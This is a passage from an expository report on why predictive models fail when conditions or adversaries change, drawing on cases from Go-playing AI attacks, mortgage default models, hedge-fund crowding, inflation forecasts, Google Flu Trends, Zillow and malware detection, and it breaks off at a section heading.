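| KataGo, May 2024 | New version of the ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
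| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, after more training | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were variants of the same trick. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer noted that the separately trained attacker and the one that beat the vision transformer both still relied on rings. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but learning to defend against one did not help KataGo much against the next. Only the gift attack used a different trick. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

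Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions it evaluates incorrectly. They did not test this explanation directly.

The defences made attacks harder. Extra search almost completely stopped the separately trained attacker, and the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*. Training KataGo to beat known attackers also took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much. But the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits needed less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the program it beat.

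All these attackers trained against a program that did not change. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not try, updating a program while opponents are still learning to exploit it. This would test the theoretical argument that the side that adapts faster has an advantage.

### Later experiments in other games

Researchers measure this kind of weakness by exploitability, the most that any opponent could gain over what perfect play by both sides would give it:

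$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

Here π is the program's strategy, u is the opponent's average result and v is the result under perfect play. If a win counts as 1 and the players alternate colours, v is one half, so an attacker that wins 97% of games shows that the program's exploitability is at least 0.47. A trained attacker gives only a lower limit, because a better attacker might exist.

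Training against a wider range of opponents can help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents for a two-player game. Agents trained against a varied population of opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but a newly trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports more encouraging results for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Solly trains by playing against itself, which is meant to produce a strategy that opponents cannot exploit. The researchers trained new attackers against successive versions of Solly in a small three-player game, and the attackers' winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced versions. The attackers still made a profit, however, and stronger ones might have made more.

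### Anticipating a response and patching an attack

In both Kenya and Go, average performance on past data was a poor guide to how a model would perform once people or opponents responded to it. LASSO was slightly more accurate in the control weeks but less accurate against people who knew the rule. KataGo could beat any human in ordinary play, yet it lost to an opponent that amateurs could beat.

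Anticipating people's responses helped in Kenya because the researchers could list the few behaviours people might change and how hard each was to change. They could then predict how people would respond to a rule that nobody had seen. Go has far too many possible strategies to list this way, so the defenders trained on examples of attacks, and the next attacker found one that those examples didn't cover.

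A lender may face both problems. It can measure how ordinary applicants respond to rewards for particular features, much as Björkegren and colleagues did, but those estimates would not cover a fraud ring that invents a new way to imitate a good borrower. The lender could train an attacker against its own model before deploying the model, but failing to find a weakness would provide only limited reassurance. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many enthusiasts and professionals had studied its games, before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack.

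## The record in economics, finance and public health

In the Kenyan and Go experiments, researchers knew what had changed because they had changed it themselves. When a model fails in business or government, far more is at stake, but several explanations usually fit the failure, so investigators have to look for facts that only one of them predicts.

### Subprime mortgages

Between 1997 and 2006, American lenders sold a growing share of their subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records). Investors and rating agencies used statistical models to predict defaults on these loans from documented facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Their predictions depended on borrowers with the same documented characteristics continuing to default at the same rate.

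*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) argues that lenders made this assumption false. A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to find out things that aren't in the loan documents, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. But a lender that sells the loan gains nothing from asking, because the price it gets is based only on the documents.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical documents. Ten are about to lose their jobs and will default, as will nine of the other 90. A lender that interviews applicants turns the ten away, and 10% of its loans default. A lender that skips the interviews lends to everyone, and 19% default. A model fitted to the first lender's loans will predict 10% for the second lender too. This is concept shift, because the same documents are associated with a higher risk of default at the second lender.

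The detailed figures are in an earlier draft, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. They fitted a default model to loans issued from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold relatively few of their loans, and used it to predict two-year defaults on later loans. The model predicted that about 6% of loans from 2004 would default, but 13.9% did.

Several findings suggest that the model failed because lenders changed their behavior. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, so lenders were apparently relying on them much more. The model's errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, and from 2003 they were also larger for borrowers with little documentation. An interview reveals most about these kinds of borrowers. In a control test on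 low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, when lenders still had reason to ask questions, a model fitted to slightly earlier loans had an average error close to zero.

Falling house prices are the main rival explanation. They cannot explain the errors on loans made in 2004 or earlier, because the national index did not show a two-year fall until August 2007. For later loans, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year, then added the change in house prices over the two years after each loan as an input. The table shows by how many percentage points actual default rates exceeded the predictions.

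| Loans issued in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted each year | Refitted and given later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

House prices therefore explain about two-fifths of the refitted model's error for 2005 and three-fifths for 2006. They may explain more, because the correction uses statewide averages and the refitted models had learned the effect of house prices mainly from years when prices rose. However, the refitted models also used data that no lender had at the time. The model for 2006 loans used two-year outcomes for loans from 2005, which nobody knew until 2007.

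Rajan and colleagues also considered whether borrowers had inflated their credit scores. An inflated score should soon fall back. If inflation explained the model's errors, these drops should have been most common among borrowers with low scores, for whom the model did worst. In separate data, drops soon after a loan were more common among borrowers with high scores.

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) studied mortgages of all kinds issued from 2004 to 2016. They trained models on each year's loans and tested them on the loans from every year, which gave 169 combinations of training and test years. Both logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees, could be very inaccurate on loans from outside the training year. Lenders' incentives to sell mortgages to private investors cannot explain the failures among loans issued after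 2008, because hardly anyone was packaging mortgages for those investors by then.

Kiefer and Mayock's explanation is that a borrower's features at the time of the loan have no fixed relationship with the later events that trigger default, such as a fall in house prices. In their data, the default rate on home-purchase loans peaked at roughly 12% for 2007 and fell to 1.4% for 2015. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the logistic models more stable but did little for the random forests.

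The errors before 2005 best fit adaptation by lenders, because they appeared while house prices were rising and were concentrated where interviews mattered. From 2005 onwards, much of the error came from outside change. Kiefer and Mayock's results show that default models can fail without any change in lenders' incentives, so a failure alone is not evidence of adaptation.

### Stock-return predictors after publication

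Finance researchers have published many characteristics that predicted which shares would do well, such as a low price relative to the company's book value. A fund that trades on one of them assumes that the pattern will last. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff checked 97 of these predictors. For each one, they followed a portfolio that bought the shares predicted to do well and sold short those predicted to do badly, over three periods: the years the original researchers had studied, the years from then until publication, and the years after publication.

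Average returns were 26% lower in the second period than in the first, and 58% lower in the third. A predictor that earned 1% a month in the first period would have earned 0.74% in the second, before publication, and 0.42% in the third, after publication.

Comparing the periods helps to separate the effect of luck from that of investors' trading. Researchers try many characteristics and publish those that worked, some of which worked by luck. That luck disappears when the original sample ends, whether or not anyone has read the paper. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% fall as the most that luck could explain, and attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor and traded on it. Their buying raises the price of the favoured shares, which leaves less profit for the next buyer. The fall was also larger for predictors whose shares were cheap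 to trade, as one would expect if investors were competing for the profit.

This is adaptation, although nobody wants the original model to fail. But some evidence suggests that publication matters less than it seems. A computer can search company accounts for characteristics that predicted past returns, without any theory or published paper behind them. After the original sample periods, published predictors have kept 53% of their returns on average, and comparable predictors from such searches have kept 51%. Investors may have found the unpublished patterns on their own, or cheaper trading may have reduced profits of every kind. In either case, a similar decline could have happened without the papers.

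### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of August 6, 2007, many hedge funds that choose shares by computer lost more than their risk models had treated as possible, while the wider stock market moved comparatively little. Khandani and Lo's *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* quotes Goldman Sachs' finance chief, David Viniar, describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns were normally distributed, the chance of a single such loss would be about 3 in 10¹³⁸, so his remark is better evidence of a faulty risk model than of an unlucky week.

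To find out what had happened without access to the funds' records, Khandani and Lo (2007), in the *Journal of Investment Management* version of that paper, simulated a simple strategy of the kind these funds used. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better:

$$w_i = -\frac{1}{N}\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

Here w_i is the weight on share i, r_i is its return on the previous day, r̄ is the average return and N is the number of shares. The strategy makes money when such gaps close. In the simulation, it lost 1.2% on Tuesday, 2.8% on Wednesday and 2.9% on Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday.

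Real funds borrowed to enlarge their positions, and those that wanted to maintain their results had to borrow more as returns fell. The simulated strategy's average daily return dropped from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, probably because more money was invested in pursuit of the same profits. With $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, split evenly between purchases and short sales, the three daily losses would come to 27% of a fund's capital.

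Borrowing also turns one fund's losses into another's. Suppose a fund wants to keep its holdings at L times its capital. If the holdings lose a fraction x of their value, the fund has to sell a further fraction

$$(L-1)\,x$$

of what it originally held. With L = 8, a loss of 1% forces it to sell 7% of its holdings. Those sales lower the prices of the same shares in other funds, which then have to sell too.

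Khandani and Lo hypothesize that one large fund or bank trading desk sold in a hurry, perhaps to meet a demand from its lenders, and that the resulting losses led funds with similar holdings to sell too. Using trading data, Khandani and Lo (2011) later simulated a faster strategy that profits from supplying shares to people in a hurry to trade. It lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after, which suggests that its forecasts had not stopped working, since the losses should then have continued. They conclude that funds across the market were reducing their borrowing, and that traders who would normally have absorbed the sales withdrew from August 8.

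The forecasts may therefore have remained useful while the risk models failed. The risk models estimated future losses from past price movements, which came from a period when fewer funds held the same shares. Adaptation in a wide sense fits best as the cause, because funds' responses to the same profitable patterns had changed how prices behaved. However, Khandani and Lo had to infer the first sale from its effects and did not identify the seller. Their later analysis also found that portfolios based on measures of company value lost money from July until the end of the year, which suggests more than a one-week disturbance.

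### Shared positions in 2026

Goldman Sachs, which lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, groups the funds into three broad types. Fundamental funds rely on analysts, systematic funds rely on algorithms, and multi-strategy funds combine many teams. From Covid to the end of 2025, there was no day when all three types each lost more than 0.8%. It happened on February 4, July 28 and October 15, 2026, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting of Goldman's data. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer broadest daily losses since Covid as tech stocks tumble* reports that each type lost more than 1% on October 22.

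Investors put money into different types of fund partly because they expect them not to fall together. If each of the three types lost more than 0.8% on one day in 50, independently of the others, all three would do so on the same day about once in 500 years of trading. If they held the same shares, they would do so about once every 50 days. The four days of 2026 are hard to reconcile with independence. But because the 0.8% threshold is fixed, such days are also more common when the whole market is more volatile, even if the funds are no more alike.

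The funds shared a bet on companies that benefit from artificial intelligence. In July, "crowded bets" on these companies had already put Asian equity funds on course for their largest monthly loss on record, as Zhen (2026) reported in *Asia stock-picking hedge funds set for record monthly loss, Goldman says*. In October, an unexpectedly high American inflation figure set off another wave of selling. Goldman found that funds were mainly selling shares they owned, and that new bets against AI companies played a smaller part.

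Crowding and model error should produce different patterns of losses. If a model's forecasts have stopped working, funds using it should keep losing money after the selling ends. If crowding caused the losses, they should be largest in the most widely held shares and should partly reverse once funds have finished selling, as they did on August 10, 2007.

Much of the evidence from 2026 suggests crowding. Systematic funds lost 2% in the week of October 22, their worst week since 2024, but were still up 18.7% for the year, according to Reuters' *Trend hedge funds saw worst week since 2024 as AI stocks fell* (2026). One bad week after such gains is weak evidence that their forecasts had failed. Results also varied widely between firms. In October, Citadel's main fund gained 1.7% and Quantedge 7.2%, while Value Aligned Research Advisors, an AI-focused fund, lost 33%, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded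 trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*.

But prices did not recover as quickly as they had in 2007. On November 5, the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology companies fell another 6.4%. Investors had become less confident that spending on AI would pay off. If they were right, the fall in prices was lasting and its cause lay outside the crowded trades, and crowding only determined who lost money and how fast.

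Volatility-control funds, which follow rules that reduce their holdings when prices swing more widely, also added to the selling. They sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and late November, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*. Each fund's rule may be sensible on its own, but sales on this scale can widen the swings that trigger the next sale. This is performative prediction in which many models jointly affect the outcome. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that even an index of funds designed to be independent of the market lost 2.48%, its worst October on record.

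### Central-bank inflation forecasts

Central banks badly underestimated the inflation that followed the pandemic. The table compares some of the main forecasts from three central banks with the outcomes. The banks use different price indexes.

| Central bank | Date of forecast | Period forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | June 2021 | Year to the end of 2022 | 2.1% | almost 6% |
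| European Central Bank | December 2021 | Average for 2022 | 3.2% | 8.4% |
| Bank of England | November 2021 | Year to the end of 2022 | 3.4% | 10.8% |

The forecasts assumed that shortages would ease, that energy prices would roughly follow the path implied by futures markets, and that inflation would then return to about 2%, as it had for decades. Instead, shortages lasted, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed gas prices up further. Staff at the European Central Bank traced most of their early errors to assumptions about energy prices and other outside conditions. The errors therefore more likely came from changes in those conditions than from people reacting to the forecasts.

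The forecasts' pull towards 2% is the weakness Clements and Hendry describe, in which a model keeps predicting a return to an average that has moved. Castle and Hendry show in *Can Economists Forecast the Future?* that before 2021 the European Central Bank's forecasts of core inflation, which excludes volatile items such as energy, had also missed systematically for long periods after a shift. They call charts of these forecasts "hedgehog graphs", because successive forecasts stick out from the actual path like spines.

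A robust forecasting device would not have prevented the large error in the Bank of England's November 2021 inflation forecast, because most of the rise in inflation was still to come. The latest published rate was 3.1%, so a no-change forecast for the end of 2022 would have been 7.7 points too low, compared with 7.4 points for the Bank's own forecast.

Some of the error may have come from how firms set prices. When inflation is low, many firms change their prices about once a year. When costs jump, they change them more often, and a model fitted to decades of low inflation underestimates how quickly firms pass higher costs on to customers. Workers who expect high inflation also ask for larger pay rises. Both responses would be adaptations to inflation and to the policy that allowed it, as in the Lucas critique. Critics also say central banks kept interest rates low for too long, but a policy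 mistake and a forecasting mistake are hard to separate when the forecast guides the policy.

The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to examine its methods. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and private forecasters had done about as badly. This suggests the problem wasn't peculiar to the Bank, but the forecasters could still have shared a fault, since most of them used similar models and assumptions.

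Bernanke did find that some of the Bank's software was out of date and that its main economic model had serious shortcomings, which staff compensated for with adjustments based on judgement. His twelve recommendations included replacing the old systems, learning more systematically from errors, relying less on a single central forecast, and publishing scenarios showing what the Bank would do if the economy took a different path. He also advised the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show a range of outcomes around the central forecast.

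The Bank has since changed how it presents its decisions. In 2025 it published alternative scenarios for inflation, and since November of that year each member of its rate-setting committee has explained their own reasoning in the published minutes. A scenario of persistent inflation can prepare a committee to act sooner, but it does not make the central forecast more accurate. No shock as large as the one in 2022 has yet tested the new approach.

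### Google Flu Trends

American health authorities count visits to doctors for flu-like illness, but the figures take a week or two to appear. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated current flu levels from people's searches. Its engineers had compared 50 million search terms with the official counts and kept the 45 that best matched those counts. The estimates depended on people continuing to search in the same way when they had flu, and not searching that way at other times.

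Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in the spring of 2009, which came outside the usual flu season, and Google revised it. It then began to overestimate flu, and at the peak of the 2012–13 season its estimate was about double the official figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues, found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The table gives the average error in the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness.

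| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.49 |
| Projection from the latest official figures | 0.31 |
| Both combined | 0.23 |

The model therefore did worse than a simple projection of old data, but search data were still useful once their level was corrected with official figures. Differencing similarly helped models of British output after 2008.

Lazer and colleagues suspect that news coverage of a severe flu season led healthy people to search for symptoms. They also suspect changes to Google's search engine. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both features could produce more flu searches for the same number of patients. Neither the news coverage nor the new features were a response to Flu Trends, so both were changes from outside the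 model, even though Google made both the model and the features.

Overfitting is a strong rival explanation. With 50 million candidate search terms, even if one unrelated term in 100,000 matched the official counts by chance, 500 would match. Many things people search for are seasonal and come in winter, as flu does, and the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. A model that partly detects winter would miss a spring epidemic even if people searched the same way as before. Overfitting explains the 2009 failure well, but the later run of errors in one direction less well. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

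### Zillow's house purchases

The American property website Zillow began buying houses in 2018. Its algorithms estimated what each house would sell for a few months later, and the company offered the owner a price that left room for repairs and a profit. The business depended on forecasting local prices over that period.

In the first half of 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow expected, and it made money on the difference. The rise then slowed, and Zillow's return on a house went from a gain of almost 6% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. In November it wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, closed the business and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected.

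Outside change may not explain all of Zillow's loss. Opendoor, its largest competitor, bought houses in the same market and took no comparable loss that quarter. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Zillow had also raised its offers above what its algorithm suggested, because it was buying fewer houses than planned. If so, part of the loss came from managers overriding the model.

Sellers may have contributed too. An owner knows about the damp cellar and the noisy neighbours, and can refuse a low offer. Suppose that Zillow's offers are right on average, with errors that are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that owners know the true value and accept only offers above it. The average overpayment on the houses Zillow actually buys is then

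$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

or 4% if σ is 5%. The valuations would pass a test on all houses and still lose money on the ones that Zillow bought. In practice some owners accept a little less for a quick sale, which reduces the effect. This problem existed from the start, however, so it cannot by itself explain why profits turned into losses within months.

Opendoor's escape lasted only until 2022, when American house prices began to fall and it wrote down its houses by $573 million in a single quarter. This suggests that the business itself was vulnerable to sudden price changes, and that Zillow's decisions made Zillow vulnerable earlier.

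### Forecasts by language models and by people

Supporters of language models hope that the models can use news reports to anticipate such changes. A fair test requires forecasts made before the outcome. A researcher can instead ask a model to forecast 2022 inflation as if it were 2021, but the model's training data may include text about 2022. Telling the model to ignore later events does not remove that information.

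In *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's forecasts of American inflation, collected in real time, with its forecasts for past periods. The forecasts for past periods were about as accurate as standard benchmarks, but the real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale. The test on past data may never have measured forecasting skill, which would explain the difference without a structural break. The result applies to the versions of ChatGPT tested. Later models may do better, but a good score on past data would not be evidence that they do.

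When a model fails, people often fall back on human judgement, which can fail in the same way. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about the future of AI and other technologies. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

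Superforecasters put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 2%, and AI experts put it at about 9%. Both groups' median forecasts for when it would happen were 2030 or later. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

People with general forecasting skill evidently still underestimated a fast-moving trend. Outside change partly explains this, but many of the forecasters may have been too cautious about a trend already under way. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on other tests, but the same progress raises all of these scores, so the errors may reflect one mistake about the pace of AI. They are poor evidence of how the same people would judge a new kind of fraud.

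### How selection distorts the record

These cases became known because the failures were large and public, and somebody had the data to study them. A model that predicts defaults adequately for ten years seldom becomes the subject of a paper. The share of failures in the published record can therefore be very different from the share among all models in use:

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{reported}) = \frac{p\,f}{p\,f + (1-p)\,s}$$

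A list of famous failures is almost useless for estimating how often models fail, because nobody knows what share of failures or successes gets reported. If 5% of models fail, and half of the failures but only 1% of the successes get reported, then 72% of the reported cases are failures. That share would be the same if half of all models failed and failures were 2.6 times as likely as successes to be reported.

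The record also doesn't show whether failures are becoming more common, because recent ones may be better documented. Goldman's data on fund returns are far more detailed than anything available for 1987, and a new kind of model attracts investigators. Other failures may go unrecorded, since a bank that loses money on a bad model may not disclose it and a hedge fund that closes may drop out of the databases. The true failure rate could be higher or lower than the record suggests.

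The mix of causes in the documented cases is just as unreliable. Outside change shows up in public data, such as gas prices or house price indexes. Adaptation is harder to prove because it usually takes private data on what people did differently. Rajan and colleagues could study it only because they had detailed records of individual loans. A shortage of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that adaptation is rare.

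Studies that fix their sample in advance partly avoid the bias of selecting cases where models failed. Kiefer and Mayock tested every combination of training year and test year, including those in which the models might have done well. McLean and Pontiff followed every predictor on their list, but the list included only predictors that had succeeded in their original studies, so some later decline was almost certain. Stock and Watson chose their economic series without first looking for the ones that had broken.

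Even these studies cannot be used to compare safeguards, because the models they tested had none. The famous cases underrepresent safeguards that worked, because a disaster that was prevented draws little attention. A lender in 2005 might have noticed that too many new borrowers were missing their first payments, gone back to interviewing applicants and lost little money. Its default model would have failed as badly as other lenders' models, but researchers would have had no reason to write about it.

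## The record in malware detection, fraud and war

Mortgage lenders and hedge funds made models fail as a side effect of pursuing profit, but the writers of malicious software (malware) gain directly when a detector misses their programs. Fraudsters and enemy forces have similar motives. Malware has by far the best public record, because researchers can collect millions of dated files and test any detector on them.

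### Testing in order of date

A malware detector learns from files that experts or antivirus products have labelled malicious or clean. Researchers used to mix files from several years, train a detector on most of them and test it on the rest. Published scores for Android detectors reached 0.99 out of 1. The usual score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP is the number of malicious files the detector catches, FP the number of clean files it flags by mistake, and FN the number of malicious files it misses.

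Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed in *TESSERACT* that mixing the dates of training and test data inflates a malware detector's F1 score. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split puts members of nearly every family into the training data. In use, a detector must also classify programs from families that did not exist when it was trained. On 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, two well-known detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 with mixed dates. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on those from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

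A fair test of a malware detector needs training files that predate the test files, clean and malicious files from the same period, and a realistic share of malware, which for Android is around 10%. If the clean files are newer than the malicious ones, a detector can score well by recognising recent Android functions. The share of malware also changes the score. A detector that catches 80% of malware and flags 5% of clean files has an F1 of 0.71 if a tenth of the files are malicious and 0.89 if nine-tenths are.

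Tests that follow all these rules can still give different results. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets that cover the same years and follow the rules, and five detectors all scored higher on one than on the other. The easier dataset counted a file as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it, which probably excluded less obvious malware. The harder one required only four. The datasets also drew on different app stores and dated the apps differently. Apps are hard to date because old malware comes back, so a file may reach a detector years after it was created.

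### How quickly detectors decay

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014. The best F1 score, out of 100, was 97 on other apps from those years, 59 on apps from 2016–17 and 48 on apps from 2018–25. Scores fell because the detectors missed more malware. One detector's miss rate rose from 2% to 64% while its false-alarm rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so an operator who watched only false alarms would have thought it was improving.

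Retraining recovers much of the lost performance if someone supplies correct labels. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compares retraining on every new file with retraining on the 10% that looked most useful, such as those the detector was least sure about. The table gives the paper's best results for one type of detector, along with earlier results by Pendlebury and colleagues for Android apps from 2015–16.

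| Files tested | F1, no retraining | F1, labels for 10% of new files | F1, labels for all new files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2015–16 | 57.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Android, 2020–22 | 78.1 | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| Windows, 2017–18 | 66.3 | 90.4 | 91.4 |

Some of the gain on Windows files may be artificial, since Minnei and colleagues joined two datasets whose compilers had chosen files differently.

Labelling files by hand takes a lot of work. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 files a day. Labelling every new app in their fairly small test would have meant doing about 99 a day for two years. Letting the detector label new files itself takes almost no human work, but when Minnei and colleagues tried this on Windows files, F1 fell from 66 to between 55 and 61. Each round of retraining reinforced earlier mistakes. If a detector confidently labels a disguised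 attack as clean, it is then trained on that file as an example of clean software.

Over longer periods, even regular labelling may not keep a detector accurate. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector trained on apps from 2013 had an F1 of 92 on apps from the following year and 36 on apps from 2018–25. A method that received 400 new labels a month reached 71 in the later period, but it used a different type of model, so retraining may not account for the whole difference.

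Decay can be much slower over several months. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports no significant decline in a fixed detector over nine months. But at the same alert thresholds, the paper's detectors missed about half of the malware in a collection from another source.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a Windows malware detector that was trained on three months of files and kept an AUC above 0.998 for the rest of a 14-month period. But a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of clean files flagged 0.62% in one month. Malware from new families grew from 1.3% to 18% of all malware, and the detector caught only 70% to 96% of it, depending on the month. In the last two months, the detector caught 96.2% of all malware, while a version retrained every month caught 99.5%. The AUC did not reveal these problems because it measures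 only how well the detector ranks malware above clean files, not how many files a fixed threshold misclassifies.

### Setting doubtful files aside

A detector can also leave doubtful files unclassified for an expert to review. Pendlebury and colleagues tried this with two detectors, and F1 on the remaining files rose from 0.58 to 0.72 for one but fell from 0.32 to 0.28 for the other.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested 16 combinations of a detector and a measure of its confidence on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The detectors received 400 new labels a month, yet F1 fell by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month in every case. Setting aside the roughly 400 least confident classifications each month lowered F1 on the rest in nine of the 16 cases.

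That can happen when a detector is least sure about the malware it catches. Suppose it catches 50 of 100 malicious apps and raises 10 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.63. If it sets aside 20 of the correct detections and five of the false alarms, F1 on the remaining apps falls to 0.52. The experts may still recognise the 20 as malware, so the system as a whole could score higher.

Confident mistakes are more dangerous because no expert reviews them. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, the 400 least certain predictions contained, on average, at most a third of a month's errors. One detector misclassified 17% of the apps that one confidence measure ranked as most certain, about twice the typical error rate for all apps. With identical predictions, selecting apps by one measure lowered F1 on the accepted apps by 35.5 points, while selecting them by another raised it by 4.2.

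Herzog and colleagues found little or no decline when they used some of the same methods on older datasets. The decay rate therefore depends on the files a researcher collects as well as the detector, so no single rate applies to all malware detection.

### Unfamiliar files and evasive ones

Much of this decay involves no deception. In Kamol and colleagues' data, clean apps changed more than malware did, probably because developers adopted new tools and Android functions. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a filter sent 0.09% of clean files for closer inspection when developers had built them with tools familiar to the filter, and 29.9% when the tools were new.

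Malware writers use packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code, to hide malware, but legitimate companies also use it to protect their software. According to *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025), a malware classifier's F1 fell from 99.5 on unpacked files to 72.6 on packed ones, and the shift mainly affected clean files.

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, came closer to separating unfamiliar malware from evasive malware. They trained a detector on a year of files and tested it on two groups of malware, each mixed with the same 303,000 clean files. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

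| Malware in the test | Number of files | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Families absent from the training data | 2,709 | 0.90 |
| Files that no antivirus product detected at first | 6,315 | 0.57 |

The evasive files were much harder to detect, even though having more malicious files tends to raise this score. Some came from the same months as the training data, so age alone cannot explain the result. But Joyce and colleagues chose these files because about 70 antivirus products had missed them, and the products may have missed some of them by chance.

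The most successful attacks are missing from such figures. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as clean if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. Malware that every product continued to miss would therefore count as clean, and detecting it would count as a false alarm.

### How fraudsters and illegal sellers adapt

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) follows a fraud model over four successive periods. The model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the best retrained model reached only 0.22 in the last period. Fraud also became rarer, falling from 3.49% to 3.13% of cases between the second and third periods, but that alone would lower F1 by only one or two hundredths. The scores are consistent with a change in fraudsters' methods or in honest customers' habits.

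To measure how fraudsters adapt, researchers need to know when the defence changed and where the fraud went afterwards. *FraudFox* (2026) reports a visible drop in missed fraud after a new system went into use. But the comparison covers only the part of the business that used the system, so it would not show whether fraudsters moved elsewhere.

Britain's switch to chip-and-PIN cards is better documented. Between 2004 and 2006, British shops began asking customers to enter a code instead of signing. This check was not a learned model, but the payments industry recorded losses by type of fraud before and after the change.

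| Type of card fraud | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and stolen cards | £114 million | £54 million |
| Counterfeit cards | £130 million | £170 million |
| Purchases by phone, post or internet | £151 million | £328 million |
| All card fraud | £505 million | £610 million |

Fraud with lost and stolen cards halved, while fraud on purchases where nobody checks the chip, such as those made online, more than doubled. Online shopping was growing fast, so some of that increase would have happened anyway. Counterfeit card fraud fell at first, then grew as criminals used copied magnetic stripes abroad.

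A randomised trial can rule out that kind of background growth. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019), in *Slippery Fish*, tested inspections of vendors selling illegal fish in Chile and used mystery shoppers to track the sales. Unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales more than predictable ones. Very frequent visits backfired because vendors learned faster how to cheat. Vendors also exploited loopholes in the rules. A campaign that informed consumers achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme.

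The inspectors were people, but a fraud detector may have the same weakness, since fraudsters can learn from its decisions. The trial also supports the theoretical case for randomising checks.

### Image recognition and guided weapons

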